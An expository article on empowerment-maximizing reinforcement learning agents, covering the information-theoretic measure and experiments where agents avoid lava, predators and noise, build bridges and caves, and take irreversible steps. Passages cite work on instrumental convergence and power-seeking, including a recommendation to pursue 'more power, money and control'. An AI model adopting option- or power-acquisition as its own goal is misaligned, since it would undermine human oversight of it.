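# How empowerment-maximizing reinforcement learning agents behave in experiments

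## What an empowerment-maximizing agent is

An empowerment-maximizing agent is a program or robot that chooses actions that leave it with as much control as possible over its future. It is not given a task such as winning a game or finding an exit. Instead, it computes a number, its empowerment, for each situation it could move into, and heads for situations where the number is high. *Empowerment* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure, and researchers have since run such agents in grid mazes, block worlds, simulated robots and survival games.

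These experiments mostly use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the agent's cell in an empty maze. An action is a move the agent can make, and a policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. After each action the agent receives a reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its value and a reward two steps away for 81 percent.

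Ordinarily a designer writes the reward to match a task. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own situation, such as how new a place is or how badly it predicted what it saw. Empowerment and curiosity are both intrinsic rewards. A curiosity reward fades once the agent knows its surroundings, but Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in their survey *Empowerment* that a thoroughly familiar place remains attractive to an empowerment-maximizing agent as long as the agent can do a lot from there.

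### Counting distinguishable futures

Counting an agent's actions is a poor way to measure its options, because different actions can have the same result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv observe in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) that an agent with a hundred actions has no control over anything if they all lead to the same sensor reading. An agent that can reliably force either of two readings has two futures to choose from. Counting actions also ignores chance, since the same action may turn out differently on different occasions.

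Their solution borrows from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's action A as a message that goes out into the world, and the sensor reading S′ some steps later as the message that comes back. The mutual information between the two, I(A; S′), is the number of bits that the reading reveals, on average, about which action the agent took. One can write it as a difference:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

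Here H(S′) is the uncertainty about the reading before the action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is large when the agent can produce many different readings and each action has a predictable result. An agent facing a slot machine sees varied readings, but its actions don't affect them, so the two terms cancel.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, and a poor mix of actions hides control that the agent has. Empowerment therefore takes the best possible mix. For a state s,

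E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where p(a) ranges over all ways of distributing probability among the actions. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel. A worked example in a workshop talk, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2011), makes the need for the maximum plain. An agent has 101 actions, of which 100 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If it picks among them evenly, the odd outcome hardly ever turns up, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The best mix gives half the probability to the odd action and spreads the other half over the remaining hundred. That yields exactly 1 bit, the right answer for an agent with two options.

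In a deterministic world, where each action has one fixed result, the formula becomes a count. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the reading, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left. Entropy is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number:

E(s) = log₂(number of sensor readings the agent can reach from s)

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent on an open grid that can move up, down, left or right. It can reach four different cells, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it can also stand still and has n steps, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, at five steps. Because empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, going from four cells to eight adds one bit, and so does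 going from 400 to 800. A given gain or loss of options therefore has the largest effect on an agent that has few.

When outcomes are noisy, counting no longer works, and researchers who want the exact value use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard way to compute channel capacity. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then measures how far each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcomes of all sequences, multiplies the sequence's probability by the exponential of this difference, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and repeats until the capacity estimate stops changing. This makes sequences with distinctive outcomes more probable than redundant ones. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that one round is enough in a deterministic world. Each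 sequence ends up with a probability inversely proportional to the number of sequences that lead to the same place, as in the example with 101 actions. The algorithm becomes impractical for long sequences because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, while the block-world agent that Salge and colleagues built in 2014, which has twelve actions and looks 15 steps ahead, has about 15 quadrillion. They instead sampled 1,000 random sequences and counted the different end positions, which can only underestimate the true number. Later researchers trained neural networks to make the estimate.

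### Horizon, sensor and feedback

The formula doesn't specify how far ahead to count, which part of the world to include, or whether the behaviors counted may react to events along the way. Two agents that both "maximize empowerment" can differ on all three, so an experiment's results depend on these settings as much as on the principle.

The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which empowerment is calculated. In the ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and his coauthors used in 2005, one-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits and depends only on the walls right next to the agent. Ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and reflects how well connected a cell is. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".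 Newer work often replaces the fixed number of steps with a discount factor and uses the state at a random future moment. With a factor of 0.95, that moment is 20 steps away on average.

Empowerment counts distinct outcomes only in the part of the state called the sensor. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page. Using the left hand or the right leads to the same outcome if the sensor covers only the visible page, but to two different outcomes if it also covers the feeling in the hands. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting the components of the state that the agent seeks to control. The agent can still use information about the rest of the state when it acts. The block-world agent knew the position of every block, but its empowerment counted only the places where it could end up itself. Changing the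 sensor can reverse an agent's preferences, and later experiments vary it on purpose.

The last choice is between open-loop and closed-loop control. An open-loop calculation counts action sequences fixed in advance, while a closed-loop calculation counts policies that respond to what happens. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons to open a left or a right door. Just before it presses, a visible switch is set at random, which determines which button opens which door. Any plan fixed in advance opens either door with equal probability, so open-loop empowerment over the doors is zero. An agent that looks at the switch first can choose which door to open, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

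Most early experiments used the open-loop version because it is simpler to compute, and Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings. They also cite an example where feedback does raise empowerment, from Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010). Their expectation seems reasonable for an empty maze, where a plan can anticipate everything that happens, but it is harder to accept for a world with a moving predator. Recent work has largely switched to closed-loop definitions. For example, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts skills, which are reactive behaviors that each have a code and lead to recognizably different futures.

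### The behavior in the count and the behavior on the screen

An empowerment-maximizing agent follows a policy that moves it to states with high empowerment. The distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum in the formula is hypothetical and is used to score a state. If the agent acted out that distribution, it would visit all its reachable states about equally often. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) suggests imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Empowerment describes what that body could do from its current state, whatever its controller would choose. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same separation when it applies the measure to people, treating the maximizing policy as a way to score a state and not as a prediction of what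 the person will do.

The confusion comes partly from the founding papers, which also describe the maximizing distribution as the one an agent "should follow" to put the most information into its sensor. That is correct, but it describes an agent that uses its options, while most of the experiments are about agents that keep or gain them.

Capdepuy's thesis separates potential from actual information flow, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, turn the distinction into a pair of definitions. Let Z be the code of a skill, drawn at random from the agent's repertoire, let π be the set of behaviors that the codes select, and let S₊ be the future state. Then

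effective empowerment: E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s) under the behaviors π

potential empowerment: E_pot(s) = max over π of E_eff(π, s)

Effective empowerment depends on both the starting state and the agent's set of behaviors, while potential empowerment depends only on the state. If an agent has learned eight skills that lead to eight fully distinguishable futures, its effective empowerment is 3 bits. If the same state allows sixteen such skills, its potential empowerment is 4 bits. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so learned skills give a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment, and recent large-scale estimators rely on this bound.

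Ji and Levine illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain with many trails. A policy that maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail starts at the peak. Policies that maximize effective empowerment walk down, each by a different trail. A large family of skill-learning methods maximizes effective empowerment, and some of the papers use the word "empowerment" without saying which kind they mean. An agent that has learned to run in many directions is evidence about how agents use options, but testing whether they seek options out requires experiments with a policy that maximizes potential empowerment.

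The simplest such policy is greedy. For every action available now, it computes the expected empowerment of the state the action leads to, then takes the action with the highest value. The block-world agent does this, looking 15 steps ahead to score each state but comparing only states one step away. Greedy agents can get stuck. For example, a greedy agent that may stand still in a state worth 3 bits will never enter an adjacent corridor worth 2 bits, even if a room worth 5 bits is at the far end. Salge and colleagues describe this idleness and note that the randomness of their sampling incidentally helps the agent escape it.

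The alternative is to plan, treating empowerment as a reward and maximizing its discounted sum over the whole path:

maximize E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

In the corridor example, a planning agent goes through the corridor to the room whenever its discount factor γ is greater than one third. This discount is separate from the horizon used in the count, although some papers use the same letter for both. Mohamed and Rezende used the greedy rule and listed planning as a natural improvement, while both 2026 papers by Ji and colleagues define the agent by the planned sum. A greedy agent may therefore avoid crossing a low-empowerment region because of a limit of its rule, rather than a preference for safety.

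The phrase "maximizing empowerment" is loose, because empowerment is already a maximum and no policy can raise its value in a given state. An agent can, however, change the state it is in, including the state of its surroundings. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase for training that approaches this maximum and leads the agent to states where empowerment is high. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) lists two ways to gain empowerment, which are moving to better states and changing the agent or its environment. Walking to the middle of a room is an example of the first. Picking up a tool fits both, because the agent moves to a better state and also becomes able to do more.

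### Why researchers built such agents

The original motive came from biology. Evolution gives an individual animal very little feedback, since an animal learns nothing from a fatal mistake, so Klyubin and colleagues proposed that organisms might have some general internal signal of how well placed they are. As signals for particular cases, they suggested the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. They argued that more of any of these means more options, such as places to move to, mates to choose from or things one can afford to do. They also had a precedent in the board game Othello, where players do well to prefer positions that leave them more legal moves. Salge and colleagues later described the aim as unifying such different drives as accumulating money, becoming the leader of a gang, staying healthy and keeping blood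 sugar steady.

The 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* recommends "actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control" to anyone who does not know what to do. A footnote adds that if all actions have the same effect once an agent is dead, its empowerment drops to zero, so the measure accounts for the danger from predators without a special penalty. These examples from animal and human life are analogies, though, and the paper's experiments map empowerment in a grid with a box and in a maze.

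For artificial agents, the hope was that empowerment would provide a motivation independent of any task and produce behavior useful for a range of goals. Salge and colleagues' survey calls this the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an agent that does not yet know its task should wait somewhere from which it could do many tasks. The survey also raises the objection that the agent will not go to the state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered. For example, it would not go into a closed dead end to reach a treasure there.

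Ji and colleagues have since proved a version of the hypothesis and shown its limits. Their proof covers a world with finitely many states, where each state's reward is drawn at random without favoring any state and the agent uses whichever of its skills earns the most reward. The agent's average return is then at least about half the information its skills carry about the future, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). High empowerment therefore guarantees some usefulness, but ranking states by empowerment can differ from ranking them by average return. In one counterexample, an agent in the first state can reliably reach either of two end points, while an agent in the second state can aim at three but often lands on the wrong one. Empowerment is higher in the first state, but average return is higher in the second. If the rewards favor certain states, or if the world is continuous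 and the reward varies smoothly across it, a state can have very high empowerment and be nearly useless for the task. The hypothesis holds best when nothing is known about the future goal, which is seldom quite the case for someone building a robot.

### Caution, acquisition and what counts as evidence

Two patterns of behavior recur in the experiments, caution and acquisition. Caution means avoiding steps that shrink the agent's reachable set, the states it can get to within its horizon. Death is the extreme case, and traps and one-way drops are milder ones. Acquisition means taking objects, resources or positions that enlarge the reachable set, such as a key, a stock of wood or the center of a room. When outcomes are noisy, only the states the agent can reach reliably count. Neither term is a moral judgment, so an agent that floods a neighbor's room to keep its own dry is still cautious.

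Under these definitions, a perfect empowerment maximizer almost automatically has a reason both to avoid losing options and to gain new ones, because each leaves it with more options than it would otherwise have. Experiments are necessary because real agents maximize imperfectly. They count options over a limited horizon and through a chosen sensor, they work from estimates, and many look only one step ahead when they act. Any of these limits can suppress one pattern and leave the other in place.

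The published evidence varies in strength. Many papers print an empowerment map, a picture of the grid with each cell shaded by its empowerment. A map shows which cells the measure favors, but producing one doesn't require an agent to move, and the corridor example shows that an agent can fail to reach the best cell on its own map. A single recorded trajectory is stronger evidence because it proves that an agent can behave that way, but the researchers chose which run to print. A rate over many runs is the best evidence, though it still leaves some uncertainty. In one of their lava experiments, Salge and colleagues saw no agent die in about 50 runs. That is a strong result for a greedy agent with a noisy estimator, but it is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6 percent.

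A rate also needs a baseline for comparison. An agent that never moves will never touch lava, so an experiment on caution should put the danger within reach and show either that the agent stays active or that a random agent in the same place dies. In experiments on acquisition, an agent wandering around a small room will eventually walk over the key by chance. The most convincing test is to change only the object's use, for instance by comparing a key that opens a door with one that opens nothing, and see whether the agent still fetches it.

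## Avoiding death, lava, predators and traps

### Why death scores zero

Once an agent is dead, every action leads to the same sensor reading, so its empowerment is log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive without any special penalty for dying. In their survey, Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and speak of a "natural drive for death aversion". However, if the sensor covers only position, a living agent also scores zero when it is sealed in a one-cell room or all its motors have failed.

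The designer still has to represent death in the world model as a state in which actions no longer change anything. If a player who dies in a game restarts somewhere else with all its abilities, dying reduces the agent's empowerment much less.

A greedy empowerment-maximizing agent will also risk death if the possible gain in empowerment is large enough. Suppose an agent can reach 32 cells, which is 5 bits of empowerment, and a risky step would either double this to 64 cells, or 6 bits, or kill it, leaving 0 bits. If the probability of dying is p, the expected empowerment after the step is 6(1 − p), which is more than 5 whenever p is below one sixth. The agent would therefore accept a 15 percent chance of death to double the number of cells it can reach. A designer who finds this reckless would have to add a penalty for death. The best-known lava experiments don't test this tradeoff because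 their environment is deterministic.

### Lava in a block world

Salge and colleagues loosely modeled the world of their 2014 experiments on the computer game Minecraft. It is a small three-dimensional grid in which each cell is empty or holds earth, lava or the agent. The agent has twelve actions. It can step in four directions, interact with any of the six neighboring cells, do nothing, or destroy the block it is carrying. It can carry one block at a time, which it picks up by interacting with the block and puts down by interacting with an empty cell. The agent can climb steps one block high and falls when there is nothing under it, but earth stays in place even in midair.

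On each turn the agent applies the greedy rule to these twelve actions. It scores the world that would result from each action by simulating 1,000 sequences of 15 steps and counting the different positions where they end. The simulation follows the exact rules of the world, so the agent can predict what lava will do without having encountered it.

The agent dies as soon as lava occupies any of the six cells neighboring it, and from then on its move commands have no effect. Lava flows into an empty cell below it. If the lava rests on earth, it spreads sideways into empty cells.

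In the first lava experiment, a stream of lava divided a world of 5 × 6 × 5 cells, and the agent started on the smaller side. It usually picked up an earth block one cell away from the stream, placed it over the middle of the lava and walked across. Nearly all agents did this at the start, and their behavior varied only afterward. They generally left alone the blocks that held the lava in.

A greedy agent can build a bridge even though its rule compares only states one step away. Salge and colleagues explain that every stage of the work raises empowerment by itself. This makes sense because, once the agent has a block in hand, a random sequence needs fewer lucky actions to bridge the stream and reach the far side, so more of the 1,000 samples end there. The agent thus approaches a deadly obstacle to gain territory, which survival alone would not require, while avoiding the particular steps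 that would kill it.

The second lava experiment gives the agent no safe side. The world measures 8 × 3 × 7 cells, with earth in the four lowest layers. The agent starts in one corner, and a single lava block sits above the ground in another. The lava spreads every five turns and, if nothing stops it, covers the surface. The starting position is always the same, so all differences between runs come from the random sampling. Agents found three ways to survive:

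- **An island.** This was the most common solution. The agent puts a block down at the level of the lava and steps onto it. Sometimes it adds bridges to other blocks, and sometimes it stays on a single block and does nothing.
- **A cave.** The agent digs down, closes the hole above itself and excavates tunnels, taking care not to break the ceiling. Its empowerment is very low just after it drops in, but it ends up with more room than an agent on an island.
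- **A dam.** Blocks and a trench stop the flow and preserve a small area of dry surface. This usually depended on blocks that the agent had already moved for other reasons.

No agent died in about 50 observed trials. The agents moved around, dug and placed blocks before the lava reached them, so they didn't survive merely by standing still. After the lava arrived, though, an agent on a one-block island sometimes did nothing.

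The agents are slow to respond to the lava, however. At first an agent moves to the middle of the world and digs or stacks blocks as if the lava were not there. In the runs that Salge and colleagues plot, the agent initially estimates that each of its twelve actions would leave between 55 and 65 positions reachable. These estimates differ by only a quarter of a bit, so sampling noise can easily change how the actions rank. The estimates start to fall around turn 10, when the lava begins to cut sampled paths short, and the islands, caves and dams appear between about turns 30 and 40.

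Two features of the calculation explain the delay. Lava that moves every five turns advances only three times within a 15-step horizon, so the count ignores whatever it will cover later. Sampling also hides the loss of places that are hard to reach. If a random sequence ends in a certain cell with probability p, then m samples find that cell with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

When the agent samples 1,000 sequences, it almost always finds a cell that one sequence in 100 reaches. It has less than a 10 percent chance of finding a cell that one in 10,000 reaches, so lava covering that cell will hardly affect its behavior. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage because it focuses the agent on nearby threats. This limit did no harm in their experiments because an agent with a block or a hole at hand can save itself within a few turns. The same agent would probably start too late against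 a hazard that requires early preparation.

Under the rules of this world, the count also includes cells where the agent would die, because it records only the agent's final position. An agent on a one-block island may have four neighboring cells to step into, all of them deadly, and each adds to its score. It stays on the block because the greedy rule evaluates the state after the step, and a dead agent has only one reachable position. The agent therefore reliably avoids death on the next move, but it overrates situations in which most of its options are fatal.

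The 2014 paper reports no results for a random agent in the lava worlds, so it lacks a baseline for how hard survival is there. The closest comparison is in an earlier abstract by Salge and Polani (2013), *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, which used 10,000 sampled sequences and a similar world without lava. After about 100 steps, the empowerment-driven agent had built a staircase, while a random agent had left the blocks almost unchanged. This provides a baseline for construction but doesn't show how quickly a random agent would die in lava.

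### Lava and a predator seen as pixels

Unlike the block-world agent, Mohamed and Rezende's agents were not given the rules of their world. A neural network estimated empowerment over a five-step horizon from interaction with the world, using images of the scene in the lava tasks. The agent again took whichever action led to the highest estimate.

In one task, lava flows from a source at the bottom of a maze and eventually fills it. The agent can save itself only by building a wall at the entrance to one of the corridors, and the published images show it doing so. In a simpler version, the agent stands in a corridor and lays bricks to stop the flow. In the predator task, a physics simulation, the agent and predator are balls rolling on a surface with friction. The agent observes the position, velocity and angular momentum of both balls and chooses a force to apply. Empowerment is highest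 in regions away from the predator, and the agent learns to escape.

In these tasks, lava resets the agent and capture by the predator moves it to a random new location, so neither kills it. Both still lower its empowerment beforehand, because its choices make less difference to where it ends up. For example, an agent with eight action sequences that lead to eight different places has 3 bits of empowerment. If four of those sequences would instead end in capture and a random location, choosing among them no longer affects where the agent ends up. That leaves at most five distinct outcomes, or 2.32 bits.

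After a capture, though, the agent regains all its abilities. Its new location may well be better than the corner where it was caught, so a greedy agent in a tight enough corner could in principle gain by letting itself be caught. The scenario is therefore better evidence that agents avoid situations they can't control than that they avoid death.

For these results, Mohamed and Rezende show empowerment maps and individual paths, but no capture rates, survival times or comparison with a random agent. Their numerical check used a map of two static rooms, where the learned values correlated closely with the exact ones (R² = 0.90). This supports the estimator in a static environment. The paper shows that an agent using learned estimates can avoid lava and predators, but not how often it does.

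### A square that is dangerous only without looking

Mohamed and Rezende scored states using action sequences fixed in advance, as Salge and colleagues had done. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a gridworld in which fixing the actions in advance changes which places count as safe.

Their "dangerous" gridworld is a narrow corridor that opens into a large square with cells colored like a chessboard. The agent can only move left or right from cells of one color, and only up or down from cells of the other. Any other action, including standing still, sends it to a corner from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Valid moves also sometimes fail, leaving the agent where it is.

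An agent that looks at its cell before every move is perfectly safe, since a valid action is always available. An agent that commits to a sequence in advance soon loses track of the color it is standing on. Suppose, for illustration, that a valid move succeeds 80 percent of the time. After the first move the agent is on the other color with probability 0.8, so the best plan is to alternate horizontal and vertical moves. Each later move then has a 20 percent chance of being the wrong kind. A plan of T moves avoids the trap with probability

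0.8^(T − 1)

which is 33 percent for six moves. Even the safest fixed plan of that length ends in the trap two times out of three.

Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for sequences of one to six actions. Open-loop empowerment is low throughout the square and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent that maximizes it would stay in the corridor. With closed-loop control, where the agent responds to what it observes, the number of cells it can reach grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps, which makes the middle of the square the most attractive place. They then trained a closed-loop agent, which learned to travel to different locations inside the square.

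The two halves of this comparison rest on different kinds of evidence. The preference for the corridor comes from an empowerment map, and no open-loop agent had to walk there. The closed-loop agent did move, but it was learning a repertoire of behaviors, which raises what was earlier called effective empowerment. It showed that the square is navigable. That an agent maximizing potential empowerment would go there is an inference, but a likely one because the two values are so far apart.

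Nor does the effect depend on a trap. Gregor and colleagues also compared the two kinds of control in ordinary grids where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. They converted the learned empowerment into an approximate number of reachable states:

| Grid | Width | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
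| Open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, an agent's estimate of its own control is about a tenth as large when it can't use feedback to correct its course. Salge and colleagues had expected feedback to make little difference in most settings, and these noisy grids are clear exceptions.

An agent's caution therefore depends on how much control it estimates it has, as well as on the danger. The agent that stays in the corridor does so because its estimate leaves out its ability to react. An estimate that exaggerated its skill would instead draw it into places it couldn't handle. Gregor and colleagues argue that the options that matter are those an agent knows how to use or can learn to use. A beginner would be right to stay out of the dangerous square until it has learned to check its cell.

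Learning can also get stuck at the cautious stage. In the first of the two algorithms, a network predicts from the final state which behavior the agent was following, and the agent gets more reward when the prediction is right. The network predicts badly in an unfamiliar region, so the agent gets little reward there and avoids the region simply because it is new. It may never learn that it could do a lot there.

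### Keeping away from noise

The predator and the dangerous square both reduce empowerment by making outcomes less predictable. Noise lowers the mutual information between actions and outcomes because it leaves more uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known. An agent on a ring of eight cells, with eight actions that each lead reliably to a different cell, has 3 bits of empowerment. If each action is instead equally likely to lead to the intended cell or the next one along, 1 bit of uncertainty remains after every choice and empowerment falls to 2 bits. If outcomes were entirely random whatever the action, empowerment would be zero.

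*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), by Salge, Glackin and Polani, tests whether this produces avoidance. Two disks, each 30 centimeters across, move on a flat surface and bounce off each other. The first disk, the empowerment-driven agent, turns by up to 45 degrees and accelerates on every step, and its sensor measures its position and velocity four steps later. The second disk moves at random, travels in a straight line that the agent can predict, or stays still. To score a state, the researchers simulate 625 action sequences ten times each and treat the link between actions and outcomes as a noisy linear channel, whose capacity is quick to compute.

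A possible collision with the random disk reduced the agent's empowerment substantially, while the predictable and fixed disks reduced it only slightly. From a range of starting points, only three of the greedy agent's paths ran into the random disk, while most ran into the predictable one. The paper doesn't state the total number of paths, but the comparison is still informative because only the second disk's behavior differed between the two cases.

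So the agent was not avoiding collisions as such, since a bounce does no damage in this world and an agent that can foresee one loses almost no empowerment. In some positions where the disks already overlap, empowerment is even higher, because the agent can use the rebound to travel farther. Salge and colleagues note that the agent would avoid all collisions if they broke its motors.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, trained an empowerment estimator on recorded movements through a maze that contains one-way teleporters with random exits. Estimated empowerment drops sharply at the teleporter entrances. Entering one doesn't harm the agent and may even be a shortcut, but the agent briefly can't control where it will be. Noise therefore also lowers empowerment estimates when the estimator learns only from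 recorded data. Garg and colleagues used the estimates to guide exploring agents, including in this maze, but they don't report whether those agents avoided the teleporters.

Avoiding noise therefore only partly overlaps with avoiding harm. It keeps an agent away from harmless randomness, and it doesn't protect the agent from a predictable injury that leaves its options intact. A region can also look noisy either because it is random or because the agent hasn't yet learned how it works. Salge and colleagues point out that if the agent just hasn't learned how the region works, it would do better in the long run to explore. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead has no incentive to find out whether the region is random or just unfamiliar.

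### Whether a penalty would do as well

An agent doesn't need empowerment to avoid lava, since an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a large negative reward for touching it would avoid it too. Salge and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such an agent would only avoid lava, while theirs also digs caves to regain its mobility and builds bridges to islands it can no longer reach. A designer could reward each of these behaviors separately, but would have to think of them all beforehand. Salge and colleagues hope that a general motivation would still work in situations for which nobody has prepared a reward or a reflex.

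The reply is reasonable, but the paper doesn't include an agent trained with a penalty, which would test it. Ji and colleagues offer some support from the survival game Crafter. They report that an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned survival skills, but not the more complex crafting that their empowerment-maximizing agent learned. The case for empowerment is weaker if the only aim is avoidance. In the paper on noise, Salge and colleagues concede that if avoiding obstacles were the explicit goal, algorithms written for that purpose would do better. A designer can also make a penalty as large as they like, while an empowerment-maximizing agent loses only the bits of empowerment it currently has when it dies.

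The designer of an empowerment-maximizing agent still has to know about the danger. The block-world agent avoided lava because its simulator contained the rule that lava ends all movement, so the information that would otherwise have gone into the reward went into the model. Salge and colleagues suggest using this deliberately to make a robot strictly avoid collisions. The designer could change the robot's model to predict a breakdown whenever the robot hits something, and leave its motivation unchanged.

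## Irreversible steps that do not kill

Death always takes away an agent's options, but other irreversible steps can increase them. Empowerment measures what an agent can reach from its present state, whether or not it can get back to an earlier one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that can shut down or enter one of two rooms that it can never leave. Each room contains two states. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either state or move between them, while in the left-hand room it can stay in only one. Going right gives the agent the most power to achieve its future goals, and shutting down gives it the least. The agent can't undo any of the three choices, so the ranking depends only on what it can do afterward.

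### A drop into an open field

Suppose a corridor of four cells ends at a ledge above the middle of a large open field. The agent can drop into the field but can't climb back. It can move in four directions or stand still, looks five steps ahead, and senses only its position.

From the ledge, the agent can reach all four corridor cells. Dropping into the field takes one step, and it can reach 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 = 41 field cells in the remaining four, for a total of 45 cells, or 5.49 bits. After the drop, it has all five steps and can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, so a greedy agent jumps. It also walks to the ledge from anywhere in the corridor, because it can reach only 9, 17 and 29 cells from the other three corridor cells. The jump permanently cuts it off from the four corridor cells but brings 20 more field cells within its horizon.

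The result changes if the field is finite and the horizon is long enough to cover it. With F cells in the field, the agent can reach F + 4 cells before the drop and F cells after it, so it refuses to jump. For a field of nine by nine cells, with the ledge above the center, the counts are:

| Horizon | Cells reachable from the ledge | Cells reachable after the drop | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
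| 5 | 45 | 57 | Jump |
| 7 | 73 | 77 | Jump |
| 8 | 81 | 81 | Indifferent |
| 9 or more | 85 | 81 | Stay |

A very long horizon evened out all the scores in the 2005 maze, but here a difference remains because the agent cannot return from the field to the corridor. The difference is only 0.07 bits in this field and less than 0.01 bits in a field of 1,000 cells. An agent that estimates its empowerment from random samples could easily rank the corridor and the field in the wrong order, and one such mistake can put it in the field permanently.

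Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (2013), tested an irreversible step that does not kill the agent. Their agent starts on top of a wall between two rooms. It can step off to the east or west but can't get back up, and it can stay in place by trying to move north or south. Their method, soft-horizon empowerment, chooses a short sequence of actions, taking into account what the agent could do in the steps that follow. With two steps in the sequence and two steps after it, the agent left the wall in all 1,000 runs and walked straight into a room, 518 times to the east and 482 times to the west.

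The agent left the wall and permanently lost access to one of the two rooms, although staying would have kept both available. Leaving did not increase its two-step empowerment, because it could reach nine cells in two steps from either the wall or inside a room. A simpler algorithm that only averaged the number of reachable places treated the two positions as equal and stayed on the wall in 34 percent of its runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute the difference to how their method forecasts the second pair of steps, which favors moving away from the wall.

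In a variant, the eastern room had a 50 percent chance in each run of rotating all the agent's directions, so that "north" might move it south. With this change, the agent went west in all 1,000 runs. Going west was also irreversible, but it left the agent with more control.

### One controller in three bodies

Whether a step is irreversible also depends on the agent's body. In another of their block-world experiments, Salge and colleagues gave the same greedy controller to three agents. Each agent had its own world of 3 × 3 × 8 cells, with earth in the lowest five layers, and started on the surface in the middle. The climbing agent could step up one block, like the agent in the lava experiments, while the non-climbing agent couldn't. The flying agent could move up and down freely and never fell. Each ran for 1,000 turns.

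The non-climbing agent usually stayed where it was. If it removed the block under its feet, it would fall into the hole and be unable to climb out, which would reduce the number of places it could reach. Staying up for 1,000 turns is impressive for an agent with noisy estimates, since a single mistake would have been permanent. If it made such mistakes at a constant rate, it would have to make them on fewer than one in about 1,400 turns to stay up in more than half of runs. Salge and colleagues describe what the agent usually did but don't report how many runs ended in a hole.

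The agent's score is still misleading. Without digging, the agent can visit only the nine surface cells, but its score also counts most of the positions below because the sampled action sequences include digging. In effect, the agent stays on the surface to keep its access to positions that it never visits.

The climbing agent usually dug down immediately. Digging is reversible for this agent because it can climb back up and build steps with the blocks it removes. It built staircases to the upper levels, and the hole it left usually served as a staircase too. In the run that Salge and colleagues plot, the number of places the agent could reach rose until about turn 700, and the agent then stayed more or less at the top of its stairs.

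The flying agent also dug, but it destroyed the blocks. It took a block, moved down into the gap and destroyed the block, which required three turns per level. Once a shaft was clear, it could descend one level per turn. It reliably cleared the central column but often left the corners standing, because clearing them required leaving its good position in the middle.

The agents in these runs differed only in their bodies, so a general reluctance to dig doesn't explain why the non-climbing agent stayed still. The flying agent made the most lasting change to its world, since no action in the game restores a destroyed block. It lost nothing by this, because earth only gets in a flyer's way, but the worlds it changed suited the other two agents less well.

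### Counting only places with a way back

An ordinary count of reachable states gives a dead end the same weight as a state that leads to many others. Anthony and colleagues saw this problem in a simplified version of Pac-Man, in which three ghosts chase the player through a maze. When the player counted only the states at the end of its horizon, it was easily caught, and lengthening the horizon from one step to four didn't help. It survived longer when the method also considered even one step beyond the horizon, because a captured player would have no control during that step.

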